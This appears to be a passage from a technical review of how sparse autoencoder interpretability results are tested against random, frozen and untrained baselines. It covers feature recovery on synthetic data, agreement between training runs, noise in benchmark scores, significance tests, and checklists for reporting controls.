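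The resulting shifts, each taken at the layer where it was largest, were between 1.0 and 3.7 standard deviations of the random latents' shifts. If the shifts are roughly normal, about one random latent in six would exceed 1.0 at any given layer, and more would if each were also measured at its best layer. The p-values, which are below one in a million at most layers, measure whether the shift repeats over 40 prompts, and a random latent's shift could repeat just as reliably. Only the standard-deviation figures compare the selected latents with random ones, and by that measure the strongest are unusual but the weakest are not.

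### Concepts that an SAE encodes but a model does not use

*Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders in a Structured Continuous Model* (2026) applies a random-latent control in a setting where the relevant concepts are known in advance. The model is a small network, not a language model, that forecasts implied volatility (the future price movement implied by an option's price) for options on a fund that tracks the S&P 500. The data cover 45 trading sessions.

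A standard analysis of the SAE found five families of concepts that were stable across training seeds: moneyness (the option's strike price relative to the market price), the current price level, interest rates, and the recent skew and recent curvature of the volatility curve. On held-out data, linear probes on the SAE's code also explained 27% to 49% of the variance in four quantities unrelated to moneyness.

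The study then patched single latents by replacing their values and measured the change in the forecast. It compared each family with a baseline of randomly chosen latents from the same SAE. The moneyness family had an effect 4.49 times its baseline (p < 0.001), but the average effect of every other family was no larger than its baseline. A latent can therefore be stable across seeds and carry readable information about a concept while having no more influence on the output than a typical latent.

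The other four families may still have influence, since the model may spread a concept such as skew over many latents, so that changing one of them does little. The study did find an interaction between moneyness and recent skew, with p = 0.030 against 300 random pairs of latents. This is weaker evidence than the result for moneyness alone. Five families make ten possible pairs, and if all ten had been candidates, at least one p-value that low would turn up by chance about a quarter of the time.

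### Testing the label

Beating matched random latents shows that a latent has an unusual effect, but not that its description is correct. If the description is based on texts that activate the latent, steering provides an independent check, because a latent that fires on legal language may not make a model write it. If the description is based on steered texts, it will fit those texts by construction, so it needs to be tested on new prompts.

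Hiramatsu and colleagues used different instructions to describe each direction's effect and to test that description. A language model wrote the description from steered answers to 10 instructions. A judge then scored steered answers to 128 other instructions from 0 to 2 for how well they matched it. Directions had to average above 1.0 to be kept. Danilov and colleagues used the same 12 prompts to find each effect and to establish its consistency. They checked the judge against a human reader on 191 texts, and the human also saw 90% of the effects the judge reported. This supports the judge's reading of those texts, but not the claim that a latent would have the same effect on other prompts.

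A latent's label can also be too narrow. In layer 8 of Llama, Lee and colleagues' procedure picked the same latent for names, patient IDs, phone numbers and email addresses. Suppressing it lowered the log-probability of names more than twice as much as that of any of the other three. Someone who looked only at names would have labelled it a patient-name latent. RAVEL's isolation score guards against this mistake by checking the attributes that should not change. Steering studies can do the same by measuring several related behaviours for each latent.

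Swapping the labels is a simple control for the judge. The experimenter scores each latent's steered texts against its own description and against the descriptions of other latents from the same dictionary. If texts steered towards "cell signalling" match "medical treatment" just as well, the judge is responding to a general medical tone. The same scoring should include random directions, each with a description written from its own steered texts, because the persona study shows that a judge can find a plausible label for many random directions.

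## Recovered directions and agreement between training runs

Editing tests can show that a decoder direction has an effect, but a neighbouring direction might have nearly the same effect. To support the claim that an SAE has found the directions a network uses, researchers have to compare the directions themselves. In synthetic data, they can compare the SAE's decoder directions with the true ones. Nobody knows the true directions in a real network, so researchers retrain the SAE from different random starting values and check whether it finds the same directions. Both comparisons usually rely on the best-match cosine, which is the highest cosine similarity between a given direction and any direction in the other set. This value is above zero even for a random dictionary.

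### Recovering known directions

Korznikov and colleagues drew 3,200 random unit vectors in 100 dimensions and used them as the true features. Each synthetic activation was a sum of about 20 of these vectors, with strengths that varied moderately around 1. The SAEs had 3,200 latents and an L0 of 20, so they had the right size and sparsity to represent every feature.

The test covered TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs. (A Matryoshka SAE must also reconstruct activations from the first part of its dictionary alone, which encourages it to put common features there.) When every feature fired on 0.625% of samples, TopK recovered 99.9% of the features. The other three explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost no features. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 true features had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with any latent.

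In a second version, firing rates ranged from about one sample in 16 to one in 316,000, to imitate the long tail of rare features in real activations. All four SAEs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others recovered 7% to 9%, nearly all of them among the most frequent.

With a random dictionary of this size, the best match for a true feature has an average cosine of about 0.35 and practically never reaches 0.8, so chance doesn't explain the three features that BatchTopK recovered. But the count doesn't show whether the other 3,197 have best matches near 0.35 or just below 0.8. A latent halfway between two perpendicular features has a cosine of 0.71 with each, and counts as recovering neither. Plotting all the best matches next to those of a random dictionary would show how much the SAE had learned about the features it didn't recover.

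BatchTopK's explained variance of 0.67 is only slightly better than the about 0.62 that an untrained dictionary should reach here, according to the one-pass estimate. The same estimate gives 0.41 for a random dictionary on Gemma-2-2B. The figure is higher here because 20 active latents are a much larger share of 100 dimensions than 160 are of 2,304.

The true dictionary wouldn't do much better with the same kind of encoder. An active feature of strength 1 has a dot product of about 1 with the activation, but the other active features add noise with a standard deviation of almost 0.5. By chance, more than 50 of the about 3,180 inactive features will have a larger dot product than a typical active one. The encoder would mostly pick the wrong latents even if all its directions were right. Reconstruction error in this data is therefore barely lower with the true directions, which makes it less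 surprising that three of the methods failed and more surprising that TopK succeeded. Korznikov and colleagues attribute TopK's success to its hard limit on active latents, which leaves less room for alternative solutions.

Learned directions seem to improve reconstruction much more on real activations than in the synthetic test. On Gemma-2-2B, a trained SAE explains 0.85 of the variance, about twice the estimate for a random dictionary. The near-total failures in the synthetic test may therefore not carry over to real activations.

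Counting features also gives rare ones as much weight as common ones. If the recovered features in the long-tailed version are exactly the most frequent ones, the top 8% account for about 55% of all firings and the top 43% for about 99%. Weighted by firings, TopK would then have recovered nearly all the feature activity in the data. The plain count is still the better measure when the goal is to find rare features.

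### Correlated features

The features in this experiment fire independently, but features in a real network often fire together. Korznikov and colleagues acknowledge this limitation but argue that a more realistic setting would only make recovery harder. They also ran the four architectures on *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026), a benchmark with correlated features. It has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with about 34 features active at a time. About two-thirds of the features belong to trees, in which a specific feature such as "golden retriever" can fire only when its parent "dog" does.

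The score here is the mean best-match cosine. Korznikov and colleagues do not give the width of these SAEs, but the random value depends only weakly on width. It is 0.13 for 4,096 latents, the width the benchmark recommends, and 0.15 for 24,576 latents, or 32 per dimension. The table uses 0.14. Its last column subtracts 0.14 from the score and divides the result by 0.86, the difference between a perfect match and the random value.

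| SAE | Active latents | Explained variance | Mean best cosine | Above random | Share of the distance to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 20 | 0.897 | 0.644 | 0.50 | 59% |
| TopK | 100 | 0.947 | 0.825 | 0.69 | 80% |
| JumpReLU | 20 | 0.844 | 0.441 | 0.30 | 35% |
| JumpReLU | 100 | 0.889 | 0.499 | 0.36 | 42% |
| BatchTopK | 20 | 0.799 | 0.322 | 0.18 | 21% |
| BatchTopK | 100 | 0.891 | 0.489 | 0.35 | 41% |
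| Matryoshka | 20 | 0.773 | 0.309 | 0.17 | 20% |
| Matryoshka | 100 | 0.840 | 0.375 | 0.24 | 27% |

Every SAE scored more than twice the random value. The lowest score, 0.309, would have been below the random value in the 100-dimensional experiment. However, very different dictionaries can have the same mean score. The 0.322 for BatchTopK could come from a fifth of the directions matching perfectly and the rest matching at chance level, or from all of them matching at about 0.32.

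These results are better evidence than the first experiment that an SAE can reconstruct its inputs well without recovering the true directions. A random dictionary with 20 active latents should explain only about 0.2 of the variance here, so BatchTopK must have learned a lot to explain 0.799, yet most of its directions are far from the true ones. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found a more extreme case in SAEs that choose latents one at a time by greedy search. These SAEs improved reconstruction by exploiting overlaps between features without learning the features themselves.

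The ranking of the architectures is less certain. Matryoshka SAEs recovered features best in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's runs, which used 4,096 latents and an L0 between 15 and 45, but worst in Korznikov and colleagues' runs. The latter used 20 or 100 active latents, neither of which matches the 34 features that are really active, and this mismatch may have affected some architectures more than others.

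TopK's advantage may also be limited to synthetic data. On layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, Korznikov and colleagues found that frozen versions of TopK stayed competitive with the fully trained one, and they concluded that TopK's strong recovery was an artefact of the simplified synthetic setup. This is weak evidence because the scores they compared do not measure recovery. Comparing training runs is more informative. If TopK recovered a real network's features and BatchTopK did not, TopK's directions should agree much better between runs than BatchTopK's, but on GPT-2 the two designs agree equally well.

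### The random value for two dictionaries

Agreement between runs needs a null baseline too, and its value depends on how the experimenter pairs the latents. In many-to-one matching, each latent in the first SAE takes its closest counterpart in the second, and several latents may share a counterpart. If F(t) is the probability that the cosine of two random unit vectors is at most t, the expected best match among m random directions is

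$$\mathbb{E}[\text{best match}] = 1-\int_{-1}^{1} F(t)^m\,dt$$

In n dimensions, (1 + cosine)/2 follows a Beta distribution with both parameters equal to (n − 1)/2, so a few lines of code give the exact value. If the score ignores the sign of the cosine, replacing m with 2m gives a close approximation. Liu derived a null from the same kind of calculation and found it agreed with simulated random dictionaries to within 0.03% for 128 to 1,024 dimensions.

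In one-to-one matching, each latent can have only one partner. The Hungarian algorithm finds the pairing with the highest total cosine. Some latents then lose their closest counterpart to another latent, so the random value is lower. For two large dictionaries of equal size, treating the cosines as independent gives a reduction of about

$$\frac{0.42}{\sqrt{2n\ln m}}$$

Using one-to-one instead of many-to-one matching lowers the random value from 0.148 to 0.145 for 32,768 latents in 768 dimensions, and from 0.35 to 0.34 for 3,200 latents in 100 dimensions. The choice of matching therefore hardly affects the average, but many-to-one matching can hide duplicates, since ten copies of one latent would all have the same good match.

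These values assume isotropic directions. For covariance-matched dictionaries with an effective dimension of about 40, as in the earlier invented example, the best match among 32,768 directions could average around 0.6, close to the 0.7 cutoff that most studies use. Researchers should therefore run their matching code on both isotropic and covariance-matched random dictionaries.

Some studies divide the score by the random value, which makes settings with different dimensions hard to compare. Liu's SAEs on a 128-dimensional transformer reached an agreement of 0.73, or 2.44 times the random value, so the random value was about 0.30. On Pythia-410M, which has 1,024 dimensions, agreement was 4.3 to 4.7 times the random value. With a few thousand latents, the random value there would be around 0.11, so the agreement would be only about 0.5. Despite their higher ratio, the Pythia-410M SAEs would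 then have covered less than half of the distance from chance to perfect agreement, compared with about 61% for those on the smaller transformer.

### How well separate runs agree

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of TopK SAEs on the same data in the same order, varying only the random initialization. They matched the encoder vectors and the decoder directions separately with the Hungarian algorithm. They counted a latent as shared if both matchings paired it with the same counterpart, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each. By this measure, 42% of 32,768 latents were shared on Pythia-160M and 30% of 131,072 on Llama 3 8B.

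Even with nine SAEs trained on Pythia-160M, about 35% of the latents in a typical SAE had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Agreement between SAEs fell with larger dictionaries or more active latents, and rose with longer training.

A random dictionary would almost never produce a match of 0.7 in these spaces, so the shared latents are not a chance result. Unshared latents can match at chance level or well above it. One latent for abbreviated country names in Supreme Court citations had an interpretability score of 0.865, but its counterpart in the other SAE had a cosine of 0.10, no better than chance. Another, for common words in legal language, scored 0.91, and its counterpart had a cosine of 0.27, more than seven standard deviations above the average cosine between random directions. The cutoff treats both latents as unshared, although the other SAE had learned something related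 to the legal-language latent. Both examples also show that a latent can have a good description without being reproducible.

A cosine cutoff is still needed when the encoder and decoder matchings are required to agree. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, point out that the two matchings can choose the same counterpart even when the cosines are moderate. If each SAE starts with its encoder equal to the transpose of its decoder, as many recipes prescribe, then before training the two matchings agree on every latent even though all the directions are random. The agreement rate therefore needs its own null, calculated from SAEs at initialization.

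As in Liu's runs, agreement can keep rising long after reconstruction has levelled off. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* compares every agreement score with the score of a random dictionary under the same metric. In runs with limited compute, reconstruction appeared to have converged while decoder direction similarity was within 1.5% of the random value. Longer training raised this similarity, but agreement on when latents fire and what they do improved more slowly. The study also treats comparisons between pairs of SAEs as dependent, because nine SAEs give 36 pairs but only nine independent training runs.

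Ghosh and colleagues found a similar delay on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. They compared BatchTopK SAEs trained on less data with one trained on 500 million tokens. With 5 million tokens, reconstruction was already close to that of the full SAE, but only 2% of the latents had a strict match. With 50 million tokens, 29% did.

High agreement early in training can also be misleading. When Liu revived dead latents during training, agreement jumped to 0.888 at epoch 10, then fell below that of SAEs trained without this step, possibly because both runs gave their dead latents new directions from the same data. Shared starting values are another source of false agreement. Two SAEs with frozen decoders and the same random seed would match perfectly without learning any directions. Paulo and Belrose report that every SAE in Gemma Scope, a large public collection for the Gemma 2 models, started from the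 same seed, so close matches between its layers may partly reflect the shared seed.

### Which latents recur

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents. For every latent in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 SAEs had a latent with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. They called a latent stable if at least 95% of the other SAEs had a match, and unstable if at most 5% did. About 52% of latents were stable and 10% were unstable. Switching from many-to-one to Hungarian matching left the set of matched latents almost unchanged.

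The type of SAE made a large difference:

| SAE | L0 | Explained variance | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 0.833 | 81% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 62% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 62% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52% | 9.8% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52% | 9.7% |

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*, argue that papers should report agreement as a standard measure alongside reconstruction. An earlier version, *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs* (2025), says that suitable training choices, such as TopK, can make agreement high. The results on GPT-2 support the general point but not the choice of TopK, since the older ReLU design was more stable. Stability alone isn't enough reason to choose a design. PCA finds the same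 directions every time, but its components often mix many concepts.

The stable latents are strong evidence against the lazy-training hypothesis, at least for these SAEs. Suppose two latents in different runs match because both point towards the same feature, and neither started near it. For their cosine to reach 0.7, each needs a cosine of about 0.84 with the feature, which leaves at most 0.55 with its own starting direction. More than half of the latents on GPT-2 must therefore have moved much further than Korznikov and colleagues allowed in their soft-frozen decoder, where each latent's cosine with its starting direction had to stay at 0.8 or higher. Two soft-frozen latents that turned as far as possible towards the same feature would have a cosine of only about 0.36. Agreement between runs should therefore distinguish ordinary SAEs from soft-frozen ones, which causal editing failed to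 do.

Agreement between training runs also separates trained networks from random ones. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable latents fell sharply over a wide range of cutoffs, although some latents still received high interpretability scores. The stable directions in the trained model must therefore depend on what the model learned, and not only on the sparse structure of text.

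Unstable latents fire on 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for stable ones, and their descriptions more often mention word fragments. They also contribute less to reconstruction. Removing a set of stable latents reduced explained variance much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. Longer training reduces the number of unstable latents, but about 8% remained after 10 billion tokens.

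### Whether unstable latents share a subspace

Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that many unstable latents are different ways of dividing up the same region of activation space. The unstable latents of one SAE effectively span about 60% of the dimensions, compared with 80% for the stable ones. The main directions spanned by the unstable latents in one run also describe the unstable latents of other runs well.

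Claims of a shared subspace also need a random baseline. A random subspace with 60% of the dimensions contains, on average, 60% of a vector's squared length, so even unrelated sets of latents would appear to overlap substantially. Covariance-matched random directions would overlap more, because every draw is weighted toward the same high-variance directions. Comparing the unstable latents with these random directions would show whether the shared subspace results from training or just from the covariance of the activations.

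Gerasimov and colleagues also show with synthetic data that their explanation can work. They placed 80 features freely in 32 dimensions and 20 more in a single plane. Separate SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly, but a feature in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Many different sets of directions can describe the same plane, so each run can learn a different set. Two random directions in a plane also have a cosine of at least 0.7 about a quarter of the time. Random directions can therefore easily reach this cutoff in a very small subspace, although they would almost never reach it in 768 dimensions.

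Some apparently stable latents may therefore be merely neighbours in a crowded region. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) found that, contrary to their expectation, latents with close neighbours in their own dictionary were more likely to recur. On Pythia-70M, crowding predicted stability much better than firing rate did.

To test whether crowding alone could explain this, Lim and colleagues randomly rotated one of the two dictionaries, which preserves the distances within it but destroys its correspondence with the other. No pair then reached the 0.7 cutoff, and when they labelled the closest pairs as stable instead, crowding no longer predicted which latents were in those pairs. The rotation also moves the dictionary away from the directions in which activations vary most, so this is a weaker control than a covariance-matched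 one. A latent in a crowded region could still reach the cutoff by matching a neighbour of its true counterpart, so they checked whether matched latents fire on the same tokens. The median correlation between their activations was 0.90, compared with at most 0.03 for a latent and its second-best match, so most matches paired latents that detect the same thing.

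## Reading the gap between trained and random

Most of these controls give one score for the trained SAE and another for the random version. In the best-known example, from Korznikov and colleagues, a fully trained SAE scored 0.72 on one-latent probing and an SAE with a frozen random decoder scored 0.69. Whether a gap of 0.03 is small depends on how much each score varies between runs and on what a useless SAE would score.

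### Noise in the scores

Chanin's audit of SAEBench (May 2026) tests six of the suite's scores in three ways. It checks how much a score varies when the SAE stays the same, whether the score rises with the true quality of SAEs trained on synthetic data, and whether the score separates different SAEs and improves as they train.

To measure the noise, Chanin scored a released SAE with about 65,000 latents on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B five times, changing only the random seed of the evaluation. If s is the standard deviation of the five scores, two SAEs with one score each have to differ by at least

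$$|\Delta|^{*} = t_{0.025,\,4}\; s\,\sqrt{2} \approx 3.93\,s$$

for the difference to be significant at the 95% level. The factor t is 2.78 instead of the usual 1.96 because five runs give only a rough estimate of s.

| Score | Mean | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-latent probing, 5 datasets | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| Five-latent probing, 5 datasets | 0.852 | 0.003 | 0.012 |
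| One-latent probing, 113 datasets | 0.763 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| RAVEL, combined score | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| RAVEL, cause score alone | 0.676 | 0.019 | 0.075 |

RAVEL's combined score varies much less between runs than the cause and isolation scores it averages. Each of those had a standard deviation of almost 0.02, so a run with a higher cause score must have had an isolation score lower by nearly the same amount. Reporting the two separately is still useful, but it takes several runs.

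Evaluation noise alone probably doesn't explain the headline probing gap, 0.721 against 0.692. The gap is smaller than the threshold of 0.035, but that threshold applies to single runs, and Korznikov and colleagues averaged three. Chanin's formula for averages gives a three-run threshold of about 2.3s, or 0.020. (Chanin's own figure is 1.6s, which holds only if the noise is known exactly.) The noise also depends on the SAE. Repeat scores varied less on three other released SAEs, for which the same formula gives single-run thresholds between 0.012 and 0.024.

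Training a new SAE adds noise that these thresholds leave out. On one-latent probing, Korznikov and colleagues' trained SAEs had a standard deviation of 0.026 across seeds, about three times what Chanin found for repeat evaluations of one SAE. On causal editing, the standard deviation was 0.049 across seeds and 0.001 across repeat evaluations. The 0.004 threshold for RAVEL is therefore suitable for comparing two finished SAEs but far too small for comparing two training methods.

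Chanin's comparison of four Matryoshka variants, each trained from three seeds, shows the same problem. The choice of variant accounted for 5% of the variance in one-latent probing scores, and the training seed accounted for 71%. A different variant scored best with each seed. If a researcher had trained each variant only once, luck would have largely determined which one scored best.

Apart from reconstruction, the most reliable score in the audit was the 113-dataset probing score from Kantamneni et al., which uses cross-validation to set the probe's penalty strength. On the same Matryoshka SAEs, the SAE variant accounted for 27% of the variance in the one-latent version, and the seed for only 8%. The score still separates similar SAEs poorly, but the frozen controls would be worth rerunning on it because evaluation noise could not obscure a difference of 0.03.

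### Scores that fall as an SAE trains

Two of the six scores failed so badly that Chanin recommends not using them. Both remove latents and measure what happens to a probe:

- **Targeted probe perturbation (TPP)** starts with one probe for each of several classes, such as four professions. The experimenter zeroes the N latents whose removal most damages one probe, and the score is the damage to that probe minus the average damage to the others.
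- **Spurious correlation removal (SCR)** starts with a probe trained on data in which, for example, profession and gender always coincide. The experimenter zeroes the N latents most associated with gender and measures how much of the resulting bias disappears.

Chanin followed four SAEs through 1.5 billion tokens of training. With 50 or more latents removed, TPP fell during training in all four. SCR fell in both BatchTopK SAEs even at its standard setting of ten latents. A researcher relying on either score at these settings would conclude that more training made the SAE worse.

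A random control would not have exposed this fault. The table shows scores on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, averaged over three evaluation runs, for the L0-matched untrained dictionary and the SAE with shuffled decoder directions.

| Score | Trained | Shuffled decoder | Untrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five-latent probing, standard datasets | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
| Five-latent probing, larger suite | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.745 |
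| Automated interpretability | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| RAVEL | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |
| SCR, ten latents | 0.208 | −0.002 | −0.002 |
| TPP, ten latents | 0.046 | 0.004 | 0.002 |

SCR separates trained from untrained SAEs well here. TPP appears to as well, but the trained SAE's score of 0.046 has a standard deviation of 0.029, so that gap is less certain. A score can thus distinguish a trained SAE from an untrained one and still rank two trained SAEs in the wrong order. Passing a random control is a minimum requirement, and using the score to compare SAE designs requires further evidence.

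The table also gives an average interpretability score of 0.694 for wholly random latents, well above the 0.50 a judge would get by guessing. A trained latent that scores 0.70 is therefore about as describable as a typical random one, at least with this judge and these settings.

#### Synthetic tasks

Chanin tested whether the scores track real quality by training 35 SAEs of five designs on SynthSAEBench, whose true features are known, and building synthetic versions of probing, TPP and SCR. The test leaves out automated interpretability and RAVEL because they need real text. Chanin measured quality as the mean cosine between the SAE's directions and the true ones after one-to-one matching. The test also included a perfect SAE made from 4,096 true features and three shuffled or random-weight controls.

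Probing did best. With 16 latents, its rank correlation with true quality across the trained SAEs was 0.49 for single features and 0.87 for logical combinations of features. TPP's correlation was −0.03 at its standard setting. SCR's was 0.65 with ten latents removed but −0.64 with 500 removed. Even with ten removed, the perfect SAE scored below 11 of the 35 trained ones on SCR.

Adding the three controls and the perfect SAE to the comparison raised TPP's correlation from −0.03 to 0.18. Extreme cases can therefore make a score look more valid than it is among the SAEs that people compare in practice. Shuffling the decoder doesn't change the quality measure, because the set of directions stays the same.

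A control that ties with a trained SAE on probing may still be much worse, because probing accuracy can be close to its maximum even for SAEs that differ in quality. With 16 latents, nearly every trained SAE classified single features with an accuracy above 0.99, while the true quality of these SAEs ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

### What the significance tests show

Korznikov and colleagues compared trained SAEs with five frozen or soft-frozen controls, for two designs and three combinations of model and layer, which makes 30 comparisons per score. For each comparison they ran a one-sided Welch test, which checks whether the trained SAE's average over three seeds is higher than the control's by more than the spread between seeds would explain:

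$$t = \frac{\bar{x}_{\text{trained}}-\bar{x}_{\text{control}}}{\sqrt{s_{\text{trained}}^2/3+s_{\text{control}}^2/3}}$$

The trained SAE was significantly better in 30 of 30 comparisons on explained variance, 21 of 30 on one-latent probing and 20 of 30 on causal editing. If the controls matched the trained SAEs, one or two comparisons out of 30 would be significant by chance. Removing the control that collapsed on Llama-3-8B changes the counts to 29 of 29, 20 of 29 and 19 of 29. These counts are hard to reconcile with a general claim that random baselines match trained SAEs.

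The headline probing comparison is one of the nine that were not significant. The published means and standard deviations give a t of 1.7 and a p-value of about 0.09. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.025 to 0.083, so the result does not show that the frozen decoder matches the trained SAE. At the upper end of the interval, the frozen decoder would have lost more than a third of the trained SAE's lead over guessing.

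With three seeds and this much noise, a measured gap has to exceed about 0.04 to be significant, so the test would miss a true gap of that size about half the time. On Llama-3-8B, the isotropic frozen decoder trailed the trained SAE by 0.057, almost twice the headline gap, and the difference still wasn't significant.

Showing that two SAEs perform equally well requires an equivalence test. The experimenter decides in advance how large a difference would matter, say 0.02, and claims equivalence only if the whole 90% interval for the difference lies between −0.02 and 0.02. The interval for the headline comparison is −0.011 to 0.069, which is much too wide. If the true difference were zero, the test would need about 20 seeds of each version for an 80% chance of passing. At 12 GPU-hours per SAE, one comparison would take about 20 GPU-days.

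Pairing the runs could reduce the number needed. Korznikov and colleagues gave the trained SAE and its controls the same data order. An experimenter who also evaluates each pair with the same seed can analyse the differences within pairs, which cancels any noise shared by both runs. Publishing every run's score, instead of only a mean and a standard deviation, would let readers do this analysis themselves.

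### Taking the best of several controls

In their tables, Korznikov and colleagues compare the trained SAE on each score with whichever control did best on that score. For the BatchTopK SAE on layer 12, the best control is the soft-frozen decoder on explained variance and editing, and the covariance-matched frozen decoder on probing. The abstract combines results in the same way, with 0.73 for editing from one control and 0.69 for probing from another.

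No single control achieved both results. The soft-frozen decoder scored only 0.659 on probing, and the covariance-matched frozen decoder scored only 0.554 on editing. The experiments didn't produce one random SAE that nearly equals the trained one on everything, though a reader could easily infer that from seeing the three pairs of numbers side by side.

The highest of several noisy scores also tends to be too high. If all five controls had the same true probing accuracy and varied between seeds as much as the published ones do on layer 12, the highest of their five mean scores would exceed that accuracy by about 0.013 on average, nearly half the headline gap. The real controls differ in true accuracy, so the actual bias is probably smaller.

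Choosing the best control can still be legitimate. One counterexample is enough to show that a high editing score doesn't require directions far from a random start, even if the same SAE does badly at probing. But the experimenter should retrain the chosen control with new seeds and report the new scores, because selecting for high scores biases the old ones upward. The table should also include the other controls, because each one tests a different claim.

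### How much of the scale the control covers

Korznikov and colleagues express the headline probing gap as 4.0% of the trained SAE's accuracy. Because guessing already gives 0.50, it is more informative to calculate how much of the trained SAE's lead over guessing the control reaches:

$$\frac{0.692-0.5}{0.721-0.5} = \frac{0.192}{0.221} \approx 87\%$$

By this measure the loss is 13% instead of 4%. The same control reaches 75% on layer 19 of Gemma-2-2B and 71% on Llama-3-8B, so the headline figure comes from the setting where the control did best. The percentage is also imprecise, because its numerator and denominator are both noisy. Given the spread between seeds, the true value for layer 12 could be from about two thirds to slightly above 100%.

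The calculation needs a sensible zero, and for some scores the choice changes the answer. On causal editing, the isotropic frozen decoder scored 0.562 and the trained SAE 0.720. An edit that copies nothing scores about 0.5, and with that as zero the control reaches 28%. Chanin's shuffled and untrained SAEs scored only 0.29, probably because their reconstructions destroy most of what the model knows about the city. With 0.29 as zero, the same control reaches

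$$\frac{0.562-0.29}{0.720-0.29} = \frac{0.272}{0.430} \approx 63\%$$

Both percentages are correct, but they apply to different claims. For the claim that latents separate a city's country from its language, 0.5 is the better zero point. A zero point of 0.29 suits the broader claim that the SAE preserves anything useful, but that figure comes from a different SAE, so an experimenter should measure it again in the setup being tested.

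An untrained dictionary is often the most useful baseline. In Chanin's experiment, it achieved 68% of the trained SAE's lead over guessing on five-latent probing and 67% on automated interpretability, so about two thirds of that lead required no SAE training. Part of a frozen control's score also requires no training. The isotropic frozen decoder has an explained variance of 0.43, which is 50% of the trained SAE's 0.852. But an untrained dictionary should reach 0.41, and the frozen decoder covers only 5% of the distance from there to the trained SAE's score.

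### From scores to conclusions

The abstract in the first version of Korznikov and colleagues' paper ended by concluding that "SAEs in their current state do not reliably decompose models' internal mechanisms". The revised version concludes instead that the standard metrics are not enough to establish that they do.

The revision fits the evidence better, because a tie with a control doesn't show that the trained SAE learned nothing. Showing that SAEs fail would require comparing their directions with the true ones. The first version included such a test, in which SAEs recovered 9% of the true features, but the data were synthetic. That version's closing paragraph was already more cautious than its abstract.

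The revised conclusion holds for editing scores, which a soft-frozen decoder can match, but it is still too broad if it covers every metric and control. Explained variance separated trained SAEs from every control, and one-latent probing separated them from nearly all the frozen encoders, so those scores give evidence of learning.

Later papers can omit these distinctions when they cite the result. Chanin's summary of related work states that "random-feature baselines match trained SAEs" on interpretability, probing and editing. Two of the three results behind that sentence come from soft-frozen decoders, whose directions are partly learned, and the third comes from an SAE with a fully trained encoder. Chanin's own untrained dictionary matched the trained SAE on none of the three.

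### Checklists

Korznikov and colleagues recommend four steps for anyone who presents standard metrics as proof that a new SAE design learns meaningful features:

1. Train the three frozen baselines alongside the new SAE, with the same data and hyperparameters. Use covariance-matched directions for the frozen decoder and isotropic ones for the frozen encoder and soft-frozen decoder.
2. Evaluate all four on the metrics that the argument relies on.
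3. Use several seeds where feasible, to confirm that the gaps are stable.
4. Read the gap on each metric separately, without reducing them to one pass or fail.

These steps are practical for most projects, and the fourth helps prevent the most common misreading. But they don't include an untrained dictionary or a randomised network. They also use only one starting distribution per control, even though the covariance-matched frozen decoder collapsed in one of the published configurations. Finally, they are designed for claims about a whole dictionary, but many SAE papers make claims about single latents. The table below pairs each kind of claim with a control that can test it.

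| Claim | Control | What to compare |
|---|---|---|
| Learned directions improve reconstruction | Frozen decoder, with both kinds of random direction, at the same L0 | Unexplained variance |
| Training made the latents interpretable | Untrained dictionary or frozen encoder, with matched firing rates | Scores on the same judge, with hard negatives |
| The latents reflect what the language model learned | SAE trained on a re-randomised network | Scores among latents with similar token entropy, or agreement between runs |
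| A latent detects a concept | Best latent from an untrained dictionary of equal width, selected the same way | Accuracy on held-out texts |
| Learned directions make editing work | Frozen decoder, with a newly trained mask | Cause and isolation scores, each averaged over several runs |
| A particular latent controls a behaviour | Other live latents from the same dictionary, with edits of equal size at the same tokens | The latent's rank among at least 19 controls |
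| The SAE found directions that the data determine | SAEs trained from other seeds, and random dictionaries | Best-match cosines above the random value |
| A new design is better than an old one | The old design, retrained from several seeds | The gap relative to variation between training runs |

The last row has no random control because its claim compares two designs. Both can be far better than a random dictionary and equally good, so that control wouldn't show whether one is better than the other.

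Whichever control a paper uses, a reader can check how it reports the result:

1. The paper states which parts of the control are random, which are learned, and how the experimenters matched L0 and firing rates.
2. It gives the score of a useless SAE in the same setup, and doesn't assume 0.5.
3. It reports every control on every score, including runs that collapsed, and excludes collapsed runs from averages and counts of wins.
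4. It separates repeat evaluations from repeat training runs and gives an interval for each gap.
5. It claims a tie only after an equivalence test with a margin chosen in advance.
6. It names the control, the score and the model in its conclusion. "A soft-frozen decoder edits as well as a trained SAE on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B" is a claim that the data can support, while "random SAEs match trained ones" is not.
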